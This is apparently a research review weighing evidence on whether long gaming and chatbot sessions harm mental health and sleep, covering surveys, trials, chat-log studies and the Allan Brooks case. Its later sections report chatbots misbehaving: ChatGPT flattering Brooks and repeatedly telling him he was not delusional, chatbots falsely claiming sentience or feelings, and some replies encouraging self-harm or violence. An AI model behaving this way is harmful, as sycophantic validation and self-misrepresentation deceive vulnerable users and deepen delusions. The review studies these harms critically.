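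There is a plausible mechanism here that would make the later hours more dangerous than the first, and getting up to walk around would help. It would apply equally to someone who talked to a chatbot for a day and a night. But newspapers are more likely to connect a death with gaming if the session was extraordinarily long, so the cases cannot show how much the risk rises with length. One of them was a 35-year-old who had been streaming for 22 hours and was later found to have died of a fentanyl overdose. Such deaths are also extremely rare. The researchers very roughly estimate one a year for every 30 million young men with gaming disorder.

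### Sleep after a long evening of play

Experiments on sleep avoid selection bias because the researchers decide how long each person plays. An early experiment used 50 minutes of play before bed. Michael Gradisar, one of the researchers, told the American Academy of Sleep Medicine that very few teenagers would stop after 50 minutes and that longer play might have larger effects.

In *The impact of prolonged violent video-gaming on adolescent sleep* (King, Gradisar and colleagues, 2013), seventeen boys with an average age of 16, all normally good sleepers, spent two nights in a sleep laboratory. They played a fast, violent game that was new to them for 50 minutes on one night and 150 on the other, then went to bed at their usual time. After the longer session they slept 27 minutes less, and the share of their time in bed spent asleep fell below 85%. They also thought they had taken 17 minutes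 longer to fall asleep.

This is good evidence that a longer session can cause harm. The boys' loss of sleep was not due to staying up late. Excitement does not seem to explain it either, because their heart rates were no higher on the long night than on the short one. With only 17 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain.

The experiment also cannot show that harm begins only after prolonged play, although researchers sometimes cite it as evidence of this. It compared only sessions of 50 and 150 minutes, which cannot distinguish a constant risk from a late rise. If the risk were constant and every minute of play reduced sleep by 0.27 minutes, the boys would lose 27 more minutes of sleep after the longer session. They would also lose 27 more minutes if the first 100 minutes of play were harmless and each minute after that reduced sleep by 0.54 minutes. The experiment does not establish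 whether even 50 minutes was harmless, because it included no night without gaming.

*The effects of prolonged single night session of videogaming on sleep* (Hartmann, Pelzl and colleagues, 2019) used much longer sessions. Eighteen male participants played the shooting game Counter-Strike on one Saturday night and the board game Monopoly on another, for five hours each time. Their levels of melatonin, a hormone that helps to regulate sleep, were lower after the video game. But both sessions were the same length, so the study compared two kinds of game rather than long and short sessions.

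Outside the laboratory, the effects look smaller. *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults* (Földes, 2026) matched logs from Nintendo, Xbox and Steam with surveys of 1,578 adults in Britain and the United States. For every extra 10 minutes that people played between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. on an average day, they were 0.9 percentage points more likely to rate their sleep as bad. But they did not sleep noticeably less, feel sleepier in the daytime or report lower well-being. The results rule out a loss of more than about seven minutes of sleep a night for every extra 36 minutes of late play.

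Földes also compared each person with themselves, using 15,842 daily diary entries from 1,271 people. Those who habitually played late reported worse sleep than those who did not, but people did not report significantly worse sleep on nights when they played later or longer than was normal for them. This pattern is hard to reconcile with harm that rises late in a session. Selection would produce it, since people who sleep badly may pass the time with games. So would a slow build-up, if months of late play spoiled sleep while a single night made little difference.

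If only long late-night sessions disturbed sleep, sleep problems should rise more steeply beyond a certain amount of late play. However, a straight line fitted the diary data better than a curve. The typical participant averaged only about nine minutes of late play a day, and the analysis capped the most extreme values, so the study provided little evidence about long nights. It also relied on people's own ratings of their sleep, and the diary analysis was exploratory.

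The two sets of results need not conflict. King and colleagues assigned an unfamiliar violent game to teenagers and added 100 minutes to their evening, whereas Földes studied adults playing games they had chosen, mostly for much less time. Perhaps long sessions disturb teenagers' sleep while ordinary late play hardly affects adults. *Habitual Videogame Playing Does Not Compromise Subjective Sleep Quality* (2023) reports that, in a questionnaire study by Altintas and colleagues, trouble falling asleep and disturbed nights were associated with addictive and compulsive play but not with session length.

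### Tiredness and the ability to stop

Players might become less able to stop as the hours pass, because they are tired or have lost track of time. The late-rise account could therefore be true even if they don't feel bad.

In an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2017), which Földes mentions, adolescents prone to flow (deep absorption in an activity) went to bed about 90 minutes later when they played a challenging game. They seem to have had difficulty stopping. But here absorption made the session long. If absorption comes first, long sessions are a sign of lost control, whereas the late-rise account requires them to cause it.

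*Physiological and Cognitive Functions Following a Discrete Session of Competitive Esports Gaming* (Sousa, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) tested players before and after a session of competitive gaming. Afterwards they reacted faster but made more mistakes, and they were worse at inhibition, the ability to hold back a response. This is weak evidence that gaming wears down the self-control people need to stop playing. Fast games reward quick reactions, so the players may have carried that style over into the test, and holding back a key press is very different from deciding to go to bed.

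Research on mental fatigue in gaming mostly concerns competitive players and their performance. *Beyond Performance* (2026) reviews 48 studies of overload and related states in such players and notes that researchers do not define or measure these states consistently.

Feeling compelled to play may matter more than playing for a long time. In the study of seven games, people who felt more pressure to play than usual later reported slightly lower well-being, and those who played more for enjoyment reported higher well-being. These effects were larger than the effect of hours played, although the uncertainty ranges for the pressure estimates included zero. This pattern fits the official diagnosis of gaming disorder, which depends on impaired control over play.

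It is harder to establish whether hours of play lead to gaming disorder. *Internet Gaming Disorder, Sleep Quality, and Gaming Time* (2026), a survey of 408 student gamers in Riyadh, found more symptoms among those who played longer each day. Part of this connection is built into the questionnaire, because the DSM-5 criteria count a need to play more and more as a symptom. The students were surveyed only once, so heavy play may have led to the symptoms or resulted from them. Vuorre and colleagues cite studies that followed players for six months or a year and found little or no relationship between play time and well-being, but general well-being is a poor guide to whether someone has lost control of their gaming.

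### Whether harm waits for the later hours

Different harms seem to follow different patterns. There is little evidence that harm to mood rises late in a session or builds up, at least within the range researchers have measured, roughly the first three hours of a session and up to a year of ordinary play. Selection is the most natural explanation for the adult sleep data, and it could also explain why children who binge are more depressed. But it cannot explain the loss of sleep in King and colleagues' experiment, because the same boys played both the shorter and the longer sessions. The longer session caused that loss, whether or not its later minutes were more harmful than its earlier ones.

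Only the deaths after a day or more of continuous play directly support the stronger claim that play is harmless until a session becomes prolonged, and those cases come from news reports. For sessions between about five hours and a full day, the evidence is mainly surveys that cannot separate the effects of a long session from the reasons for having one. This range matters most for someone who talks to a chatbot all night.

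The PowerWash Simulator method could fill much of this gap. Researchers would need to keep sessions longer than five hours in the data, ask players about their mood and sleep the next day, and compare those answers with the same players' answers after short sessions. They would also need to have some players stop at randomly chosen times, to rule out the possibility that people play all night because they already feel bad.

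## Surveys and randomised trials of ordinary chatbot users

The best gaming studies recorded people's sessions and asked about their mood while they played. Research on ordinary chatbot users relies more on questionnaires about general habits, plus a few trials in which volunteers chatted for several minutes a day. These studies cover a much wider range of people than the chat logs of users who came to serious harm. But they measure use by the day or by a general intensity score, so they are better at testing whether heavy users fare badly than whether long sessions cause the harm.

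### Motive and intensity on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots. This is the Stanford study in which few people named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but about half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or partner. Its well-being score is the average of their answers to six questions, on life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

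They also scored how intensively each person used chatbots, based on seven questions, none of which was about how long a session lasted. One was about daily time on Character.AI, with answers from under 10 minutes to over three hours, and another was about how many chatbots the person felt able to confide in. The other five were about routine and attachment, such as whether people were proud to tell others about their chatbots and would be sorry to lose them.

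More intensive users reported higher well-being (β = 0.27). A positive β means that two measures rise together when factors such as age and gender are held constant. Enthusiasm may explain some of this link, because a scale that counts pride in a hobby gives high scores to contented hobbyists. The link did not appear in a separate analysis based on chat logs donated by 237 of the participants.

People's motive for using chatbots was more consistently linked to their well-being. At the same intensity of use, people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being than people who used them for other things. The researchers identified companionship use in three ways and tested whether its link with well-being became more negative as intensity rose.

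| How the researchers identified companionship | Link with well-being (β) | Change in that link as intensity rises (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use, chosen from a list | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| The person's own description of the relationship | −0.32 | 0.01, not significant |
| Share of donated chats that involved companionship | −0.27 | −0.13, not significant |

Intensity made a clear difference on only one of the three measures. Among people with other motives, well-being rose by 0.30 for each step up in intensity. Among those who came mainly for companionship, it changed by 0.30 − 0.31, or roughly zero. Heavy companionship users were therefore much worse off than other heavy users, but about as well off as light companionship users. Only about 130 people came mainly for companionship, so the estimate is rough. But if companionship became more harmful with every extra hour, one would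 expect their well-being to fall as intensity rose.

There is better evidence that confiding in the chatbot is a warning sign. The same calculation for self-disclosure gives 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30, so companionship users who confided more reported lower well-being, although this too held on only one measure. In the donated logs, 60.8% of the conversations with the most self-disclosure involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Many of these people were presumably in trouble before they told a chatbot about it, which may explain the lower well-being.

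The survey partly supports the selection account, in which vulnerable people use chatbots more. Respondents with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more to the chatbots, but they did not use them more intensively.

Using chatbots for company did not seem to make up for a small social circle. People with few close ties reported lower well-being whether or not they used chatbots this way, and the data were precise enough to rule out more than a small difference. Zhang and colleagues also found that a large social circle was less strongly linked to well-being among intensive users, and they suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human company. The same coefficient can be read more favourably, because it also implies that intensive use was most strongly linked to higher well-being among people with small circles.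 The slope is about 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below the average circle and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above it. A single survey is not enough to determine which reading is right.

If harm built up steadily over months, long-standing users should be worse off than newcomers. Half the participants had used Character.AI for more than a year, and they tended to use it more intensively. But how long people had been using it was almost unrelated to their well-being (β = 0.01). This evidence against a steady build-up is weakened by the possibility that people whom the service made miserable had left before the survey.

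The donated logs contain 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions, or about 100 messages per session. The researchers started a session at each opening greeting from the chatbot, so a session here is a conversation thread rather than a single sitting.

### What changed after a year

Researchers can find out whether heavy use comes before or after low well-being by following the same people over time. *Living with AI Companions* reports on 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a second survey about 12 months later.

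Losing 63% of the sample is serious, though much of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this by modelling who returned, but such a model can only correct for differences that they measured or can reasonably infer.

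The study found no clear sign that heavy chatbot use gradually lowers well-being. With initial well-being and later use held constant, the link between intensity of use at the start and well-being a year later was −0.03, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.06. Initial well-being predicted later well-being far better, at 0.75.

The significant link was between intensity of use and well-being in the second survey. People whose use at that point was one standard deviation above average reported well-being about 0.08 standard deviations lower. The link was somewhat stronger, at −0.12, among the 331 people still using chatbots.

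The paper's claim that sustained use "predicts" lower well-being rests on multiplying two numbers. The first, 0.42, links intensity of use at the start to intensity a year later. The second, −0.08, links intensity a year later to well-being at that time. The paper presents their product, about −0.03, as an indirect effect of early use. But the 0.42 means only that heavy users tend to remain heavy users. Both measures behind the −0.08 come from the same survey, so it could equally mean that people who feel worse use chatbots more. The published models do not test whether low well-being at the start predicts heavier use later.

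The researchers tried to check whether the timing mattered by simulating each person's use between the surveys as a blend of the two real measurements. The link with later well-being was negative in every version, but it weakened as the blend moved towards the earlier measurement. Perhaps only recent use affects how people feel, or perhaps the two simply change at the same time.

Time spent with other people may explain the link between chatbot use and well-being. Participants who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Once the researchers accounted for this, the remaining link between chatbot use and well-being was no longer significant. But they asked about face-to-face time only in the second survey, with a single question, so they cannot show whether chatbots replaced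 time with others or were used by people who already spent little time with others.

If chatbots do take time away from other people, the harm should depend more on total time than on session length. Three hours with a chatbot leave three fewer hours for friends, whether in one session or twelve. A break reminder would help only if the user then did something else.

Intensive use and the desire for companionship reinforced each other. People who used chatbots intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later (β = 0.32), and those who had come for companionship went on to use them more intensively (β = 0.40). This fits a gradual build-up of attachment, though not necessarily of harm. The build-up was far from inevitable, since a quarter of those who returned for the second survey had stopped using the chatbots altogether.

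### How much companion users actually chat

In the MIT Media Lab survey, more than 90% of companion users reported sessions of under an hour. A similar sample of 1,000 people would include fewer than 100 whose sessions last longer, and perhaps only a few who regularly talk all night.

Total use can still be substantial. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalysed a survey of 467 people in the United States and Britain who talked to AI for social purposes, three-quarters of them with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Respondents averaged about 5.5 hours of use a week, or 47 minutes a day. The standard deviation was 7.5 hours, larger than the average, which suggests that a minority used chatbots for far longer than the rest.

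Sahandi and Banks sorted these people into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who felt an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt more care and belonging in the relationship, but loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. A chatbot may therefore satisfy someone during the conversation without much reducing their wider isolation, although this survey, too, questioned people only once.

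### The ChatGPT trial, and the minutes that nobody assigned

The four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI is much larger than most experiments on chatbots. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 participants to nine groups, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT with three kinds of topic. Participants typed to ChatGPT, spoke with a version that had a neutral, professional voice, or spoke with one that had a more expressive voice. Some chose their own topics, while others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Everyone was supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

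The average of just over five minutes a day suggests that the typical participant did little more than the task required. Average daily time hardly changed over the four weeks, so participants in general showed no sign of needing more and more time with the chatbot. Even the heaviest user spent under 28 minutes a day, well below the 47-minute average in Sahandi and Banks's sample. Most participants had never used a dedicated companion chatbot.

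Because OpenAI was involved, Fang and colleagues had more than questionnaires to draw on in the trial. They also estimated how long people spent chatting and used automated classifiers to search the conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability and dependence. A related paper by Phang and colleagues (2025) describes both methods.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial slightly lonelier (β = 0.03) and socialised less with other people (β = −0.05). They also scored higher for problematic use (β = 0.04) and emotional dependence (β = 0.10). These figures adjust for each person's earlier score on the same measure. Guingrich and Graziano note that effects of this size may reflect only small changes in people's lives.

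These results are not experimental, even though they come from a randomised trial, because the researchers randomised only the voice and the topic. The nine groups should have started out alike, since random assignment cannot depend on how lonely someone is. But participants decided whether to stop after five minutes or carry on for 20, and that decision could easily depend on how lonely they were.

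Adjusting for earlier scores removes some of this problem, but it cannot account for events during the trial. Suppose a participant's relationship ends in the second week. She will probably be lonelier at week four than her initial score would predict, and she may also talk to ChatGPT for longer in the meantime. Long conversations would then be correlated with growing loneliness even if they had no effect on her, or had helped a little. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the starting scores for these already include any change during that week.

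The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, with daily time spent with the chatbot held constant, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Random assignment affected how long people used the chatbot. Those assigned to type averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for those given a neutral voice and 6.16 for those given an expressive one. In the published comparisons, the people given a voice had less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than those who typed, which is the opposite of what we might expect if extra minutes do harm.

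Those comparisons cannot settle the matter, because the voices changed more than how long people spent chatting. For example, ChatGPT's written replies were more often empathetic than those in the neutral voice (47% of messages compared with 29%). The researchers also controlled for daily time when they compared the groups, even though the voices had affected that time. Someone who chose to type for six minutes may be quite different from someone who talked for six minutes because the voice was expressive. The apparent benefit of voice therefore does not rest on random assignment alone.

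The outcomes linked to longer use varied with whether people spoke or typed and with what they talked about. Among people who talked for longer each day, the advantages of voice over text tended to fade, and heavier users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable people who typed. Longer use was more strongly linked to emotional dependence when conversations were on impersonal topics than when people chose the topic. If this holds up, a tool that monitored only emotional conversations would miss some dependent users. But here too, people chose how long to talk, so longer use may lead to dependence or result from it.

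The trial used daily totals and did not record what time people chatted, so it also cannot distinguish a single sitting at midnight from a few brief chats before dinner.

### Ten minutes a day with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had a comparison group that was not assigned to use a chatbot, which the ChatGPT trial lacked. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to text with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants submitted time-stamped screenshots as proof, and they did the task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The analysis covers the 155 who finished.

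The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (an 18-question measure of how people felt about their relationships and social lives), or in how they thought the task had affected their relationships. They differed only in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. After one week, the Replika group scored 1.95 on a five-point scale and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but no longer significant by the end.

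This is better evidence about cause than either Character.AI survey, because nobody chose Replika out of loneliness. It does not rule out small effects, because a trial with about 78 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. Detecting one as small as the 0.08 in the Character.AI follow-up would take about 2,450 people per group. The result makes a large effect of brief daily use over three weeks unlikely, but the trial did not test longer daily use.

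Guingrich and Graziano argue that participants differed in an important way that the average doesn't show. Some anthropomorphised Replika, attributing human qualities to it such as consciousness or the ability to feel. People who wanted company more at the start tended to do this more (a correlation of 0.40). Those who did it more also reported a greater effect on their social lives (0.52), and mostly thought the effect was good.

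The argument depends heavily on people's own beliefs about how Replika affected them. Those who saw more of a mind in Replika scored no differently on the 18-question measure of social health. The trial also did not randomise how human Replika seemed, so the link between seeing a mind in it and reporting social effects is another correlation. People who readily see minds in things may also readily report being affected by them. There is a hint of this in the word-game group, where players who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported a greater social impact (0.33). But seeing a mind in the program helped to connect people's initial wish for company with the effects they reported only in the Replika group.

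The researchers also looked at whether vulnerable people were at greater risk. They compared 31 Replika users who had more mental health conditions, more loneliness, lower self-esteem and other signs of vulnerability with the remaining 47. The vulnerable group did not report a greater impact on their social lives. With so few people, this is evidence only against a large difference, and it doesn't show how Replika affects someone in the middle of a crisis.

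The follow-up four weeks later tested whether Replika was habit-forming. In each group, 65 people replied. After the trial ended, 14 of the Replika users (22%) had kept talking to it, while 40 of the word-game players (62%) had kept playing. By the follow-up, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the word game.

Only six people were still using Replika after three weeks of daily practice, far fewer than we would expect if companion chatbots quickly hooked almost anyone who tried them. But people who choose to download a companion are likely to get more out of it than volunteers whom researchers pay to try one. Continued use is also a poor measure of compulsion, since someone can do a crossword every day without having lost control.

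### Trials that changed the amount or kind of contact

A five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, comes closer to assigning the amount of use. The researchers encouraged 89 people to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot for at least 10 minutes a day, and told 60 others to use AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them, and came to enjoy other people's company more. The groups were assigned at random, so loneliness cannot explain why one had more of these conversations. However, the encouragement also changed what people talked about, and the daily target was only 10 minutes.

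A direct test of the claim about long sessions would give two groups the same total time with a chatbot but divide it into sessions of different lengths. One group might talk for 10 minutes every evening, and the other for 70 minutes one evening a week. If the second group fared worse, session length would be the likely reason. None of the trials described here appears to have assigned session length, so none tests the claim directly.

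Attachment does not seem to need long sessions. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had existing users of Replika or Character.AI talk to a plain, unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants at first saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge.

Participants' feelings about their own companions strongly predicted their feelings about the new chatbot, which may explain part of that change. The chatbot also received the earlier conversations as context each week, so it could refer back to what people had told it. The number of participants fell from 110 in the first week to 84 in the fourth, and those who disliked the chatbot may have left sooner. Even so, the results are consistent with a bond that develops from one session to the next, and limiting the length of each session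 might do little to prevent it.

Other experiments varied the chatbot itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), "dose" means how strongly the AI seeks a relationship with the user, not the amount of time spent with it. The researchers varied this using a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a particular trait. They randomly assigned the strength of relationship-seeking, the subject of the conversation and whether the AI was personalised.

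One of the study's signs of attachment was whether people said goodbye to the AI. They did so more often with a moderately relationship-seeking AI than with an extremely relationship-seeking one, so attachment did not keep rising as the AI sought more closeness. Goodbyes were also relatively common with the most distant versions, so a simple comparison between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI showed no significant difference.

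The dose affected goodbyes among people who used the AI repeatedly over a month, but not among those who used it once. The researchers connect this with their finding that distress at separation from the AI grew over time. This seems to support a build-up across sessions, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the single conversation or the month of use, and people who sign up for a month with an AI may be more inclined to grow attached to one.

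## Chat logs and reports from people who were harmed

Some people who believe a chatbot damaged their mental health have given researchers their chat histories, which record far more use than any of the trials assigned. Researchers can use these records to study how extended use can go wrong, but not to estimate how often it does, because nobody has collected matching records from heavy users who came to no harm.

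### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore and colleagues found the 19 people in their log study through a survey, word of mouth, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study cannot show how common delusional talk is among chatbot users.

The researchers wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing a delusional belief or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, using the three preceding messages as context. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but the codes about self-harm and violence required a 9. Human raters checked 560 of these judgements and agreed with the model on 77.9% of them. Some codes were much more reliable than others. The raters confirmed 11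 of the 12 messages flagged as a chatbot expressing romantic interest, but only 4 of the 13 flagged as a chatbot giving the user or their ideas grand significance.

The paper gives conflicting figures for some findings, which its tables help to explain. It reports in one passage that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that only 15 did. The table of codes counts people with at least five such messages, which gives 15. The other four may have sent only a few, and some of those messages could be labelling errors. The abstract reports delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages and claims of sentience in 21.2% of chatbot messages. These figures are averages of the 19 people's individual rates, so someone with 125 messages counts as much as someone with 121,415.

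The median conversation was 14 messages long, but lengths varied widely between people. One person had 527 conversations with a median of 6 messages, though the longest had 1,542. Another had 83 conversations with a median of 196 messages. Five people submitted one conversation each.

Ten of the 19 people exchanged more than 10,000 messages with chatbots. The heaviest user's log covers 583 days and averages about 208 messages a day, and the two heaviest users account for almost half of all the messages in the study. The eleven logs with dates span between 346 and 1,006 days from first message to last, which may include long periods of ordinary use before or after the delusions.

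For 12 of the 14 people with more than one conversation, the longest conversation came in the first half of the log, and for four of them it came in the first 6%. This is some evidence that conversations did not grow steadily longer as people came to rely on the chatbot, because the longest would then usually come near the end. However, Moore and colleagues do not explain how they ordered the conversations, and the longest conversation would also look early if the log continued long after a crisis.

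Researchers could work out session lengths from the logs with timestamps, but the published tables cover only conversations.

### What the length regression measures

Moore and colleagues also tested which kinds of message precede long conversations. For each code, they fitted this equation to the individual messages:

log(R) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂F + error

R is the number of messages left in the conversation, A is 1 if the message matches the code and 0 otherwise, and F is the fraction of the conversation already completed. If the ratio e^β₁ is 2, a message that matches the code is followed by about twice as many messages as one that does not match, at the same relative position in the conversation.

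Messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, preceded conversations that were more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also preceded longer conversations, probably by more than 50%, though the paper's wording is ambiguous.

The equation does not show that declarations of love keep people talking. In a conversation of N messages, the number remaining is N(1 − F), so comparing messages at the same F amounts to comparing the total lengths of their conversations. At the halfway point, a conversation of 100 messages has 50 left, and one of 1,000 messages has 500 left. A romantic message at the midpoint of the longer conversation would seem to predict 450 extra messages, even though the conversation was already 500 messages long when it appeared.

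The result therefore shows little more than that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. Romantic messages may lengthen a conversation if a declaration of love from the chatbot makes the user reluctant to leave. Length may instead lead to romantic messages, either because intimacy can take hundreds of messages to develop or because the model's safeguards may weaken as the history grows. It's also possible that neither causes the other, since someone who opens the app for an evening of romantic roleplay probably intends both.

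Differences between people could produce the same result. When calculating the uncertainty, the researchers accounted for similarity among each person's messages, but they did not compare each person's romantic conversations with their other conversations. Romantic talk seems to be concentrated among the heaviest users. If chatbots wrote about half of all the messages, roughly 23% of chatbot messages expressed romantic interest, while the average of the 19 people's rates was 9.1%. The regression result may therefore largely reflect differences between a few very heavy, romantically involved users and everyone else.

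A better analysis would follow each conversation from its start and test whether romantic messages become more frequent as it gets longer, comparing each person only with themselves. That would establish the order of events but not the cause. The same team also uses a statistical model of these logs to study whether the user or the chatbot drives false beliefs. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues replay logs of this kind to newer models.

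The log study is less informative about danger to life. The researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves. The chatbot discouraged self-harm after 56.4% of these and encouraged or facilitated it after 9.9%, or about seven messages. The 9.9% figure is uncertain, because human raters confirmed only three of the ten sampled messages that the model had labelled as facilitating self-harm. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot, but this does not show that the length of the session contributed to the death.

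The paper's figures for violence are also inconsistent. According to the main text, the chatbot encouraged 17% of users' violent messages, but the introduction and a figure caption put that share at a third. The 17% is probably the share that the chatbot discouraged, which the caption gives as 16.7%.

Many participants seem to have been vulnerable, as the selection account predicts. Sixteen of the 19 had at least five messages expressing loneliness or isolation, and 15 had at least five mentioning a mental health diagnosis, not necessarily their own. But the table does not show whether the isolation came before the heavy use.

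### What 185 reports mention, and what they leave out

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, by Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London, covers more people in much less detail. It analyses 185 reports submitted through an online form that the Human Line Project ran between August 2025 and February 2026. 95 reports came from people describing harm to themselves, and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third person settled disagreements.

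The raters found delusional beliefs in 102 reports (55.1%). Their initial agreement on this was only moderate (kappa 0.52), partly because they often could not tell from short accounts how firmly the person held a belief.

The table shows the percentage of reports that clearly mentioned each feature.

| Feature | First-hand reports | Second-hand reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional beliefs | 48.4 | 62.2 | 55.1 |
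| Intensive use | 14.7 | 31.1 | 22.7 |
| Loss of sleep | 18.9 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| Compulsive use | 21.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| Isolation | 30.5 | 84.4 | 56.8 |
| Previous psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7 | 8.9 | 32.4 |

Intensive use is the closest of these to long sessions. It means using the chatbot during most waking hours, or repeatedly using it overnight or for eight hours or more at a time. The category therefore combines a high daily total with long sessions, the two things a regulator would most want to separate. Compulsive use means impaired control, together with either giving the chatbot priority over other activities or continuing despite recognised harm. Gaming disorder is defined similarly, but also requires serious impairment and, normally, a pattern that lasts a year.

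The percentages count only what people happened to mention. The form for relatives and friends included a question about whether the person had withdrawn from others, and isolation came up in 84.4% of those reports. It had no question about previous diagnoses, which came up in only 8.9% of those reports, compared with 54.7% of first-hand reports. It also had no question about hours of use or sleep, so the 22.7% for intensive use is best read as a minimum for this group, if the accounts are accurate.

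Self-selection probably distorts the figures in the other direction. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for 12 hours a day is more likely to suspect it of causing a breakdown, and so to find the form, than someone who used it for 20 minutes. People who had long sessions without being harmed had no reason to fill it in. The two errors do not cancel out, and nobody knows the size of either.

Missing answers weaken the median of 12 months of chatbot use the most. Only 64 of the 185 reports gave a length of use, and the middle half of those answers ran from 5 to 24 months. Because almost two-thirds of the reports gave no answer, the true median for all 185 could be shorter or longer than every known answer.

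The median length of symptoms was four months, from 84 reports. Subtracting this from the median length of use would be a mistake, because users themselves gave 59 of the 64 answers about length of use, while other people gave 67 of the 84 answers about symptoms. If the users described in both sets of answers were similar, many had used chatbots for months before they became ill.

The dates of onset are more informative. In most of the 86 reports that gave one, the harm began between April and September 2025. If harm depended only on how long a person had used a chatbot, one would expect the dates to be more spread out, since people started at different times. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI released an overly sycophantic update to ChatGPT and let it draw on a user's earlier chats. They acknowledge that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The form opened in August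 2025, which would also favour recent cases.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

The case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario in his late forties, is one of the best documented because he let outsiders read his transcripts. He had used ChatGPT for about two years, mostly for tasks such as emails and recipes. His lawyers say in their *Amended Complaint* against OpenAI (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) that he had no previous mental illness.

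On the evening of 6 May 2025, he asked ChatGPT about the number pi and remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that after 36 messages ChatGPT was comparing his ideas with those of the most advanced thinkers in physics. The conversation continued past midnight and resumed early the next morning.

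Within two days Brooks was obsessed. He and ChatGPT developed "chronoarithmics", a supposed theory in which numbers change over time. He also paid for a subscription. ChatGPT then convinced him that the theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. When he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, it replied at 2:56 a.m. on 13 May that he was not hallucinating. Two days later he sent warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police.

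He was soon spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, sleeping badly and barely eating. His work suffered, and his children noticed that he had withdrawn from them. On 19 May he told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was manic, and it answered that he was neither manic nor delusional. His lawyers count more than 50 times when he asked for a reality check and ChatGPT reassured him.

On 24 May, he described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance he had made such a discovery was close to zero. He then passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until he was convinced that ChatGPT had misled him.

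Switching to a chatbot with no history of the conversation was evidently not enough by itself. He had consulted Gemini some days earlier, and it had answered that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. According to Milton, he realised that his first questions had been leading and asked more neutral ones the second time.

The New York Times investigation, which appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, puts the total at 300 hours over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. Milton describes a 19-day exchange, which would raise the average to almost 16 hours. The transcript contains over a million words, according to Fortune (2025). Reading a million words at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute takes about 70 hours. Much of the remaining time presumably went on writing, thinking and waiting for his old laptop to run code,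 which sometimes took hours. The 300-hour total indicates how completely ChatGPT took over his days, but it does not show how the time was divided into sessions.

ChatGPT's replies provide some evidence on whether the model became worse as a conversation went on. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Adler ran OpenAI's own automated classifiers on one conversation containing more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. They flagged 83% of those messages for over-validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that Brooks was unique.

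These rates are so high that they could not have risen much late in the conversation. Even if every message in the second half had shown unwavering agreement, about 72% of those in the first half must have done so too. There was also flattery as early as the first evening. But Adler's figures cover a single conversation, the rates varied between conversations, and ChatGPT could draw on what it had stored from earlier ones. The rates were also not compared with how often the classifiers flag ordinary chats.

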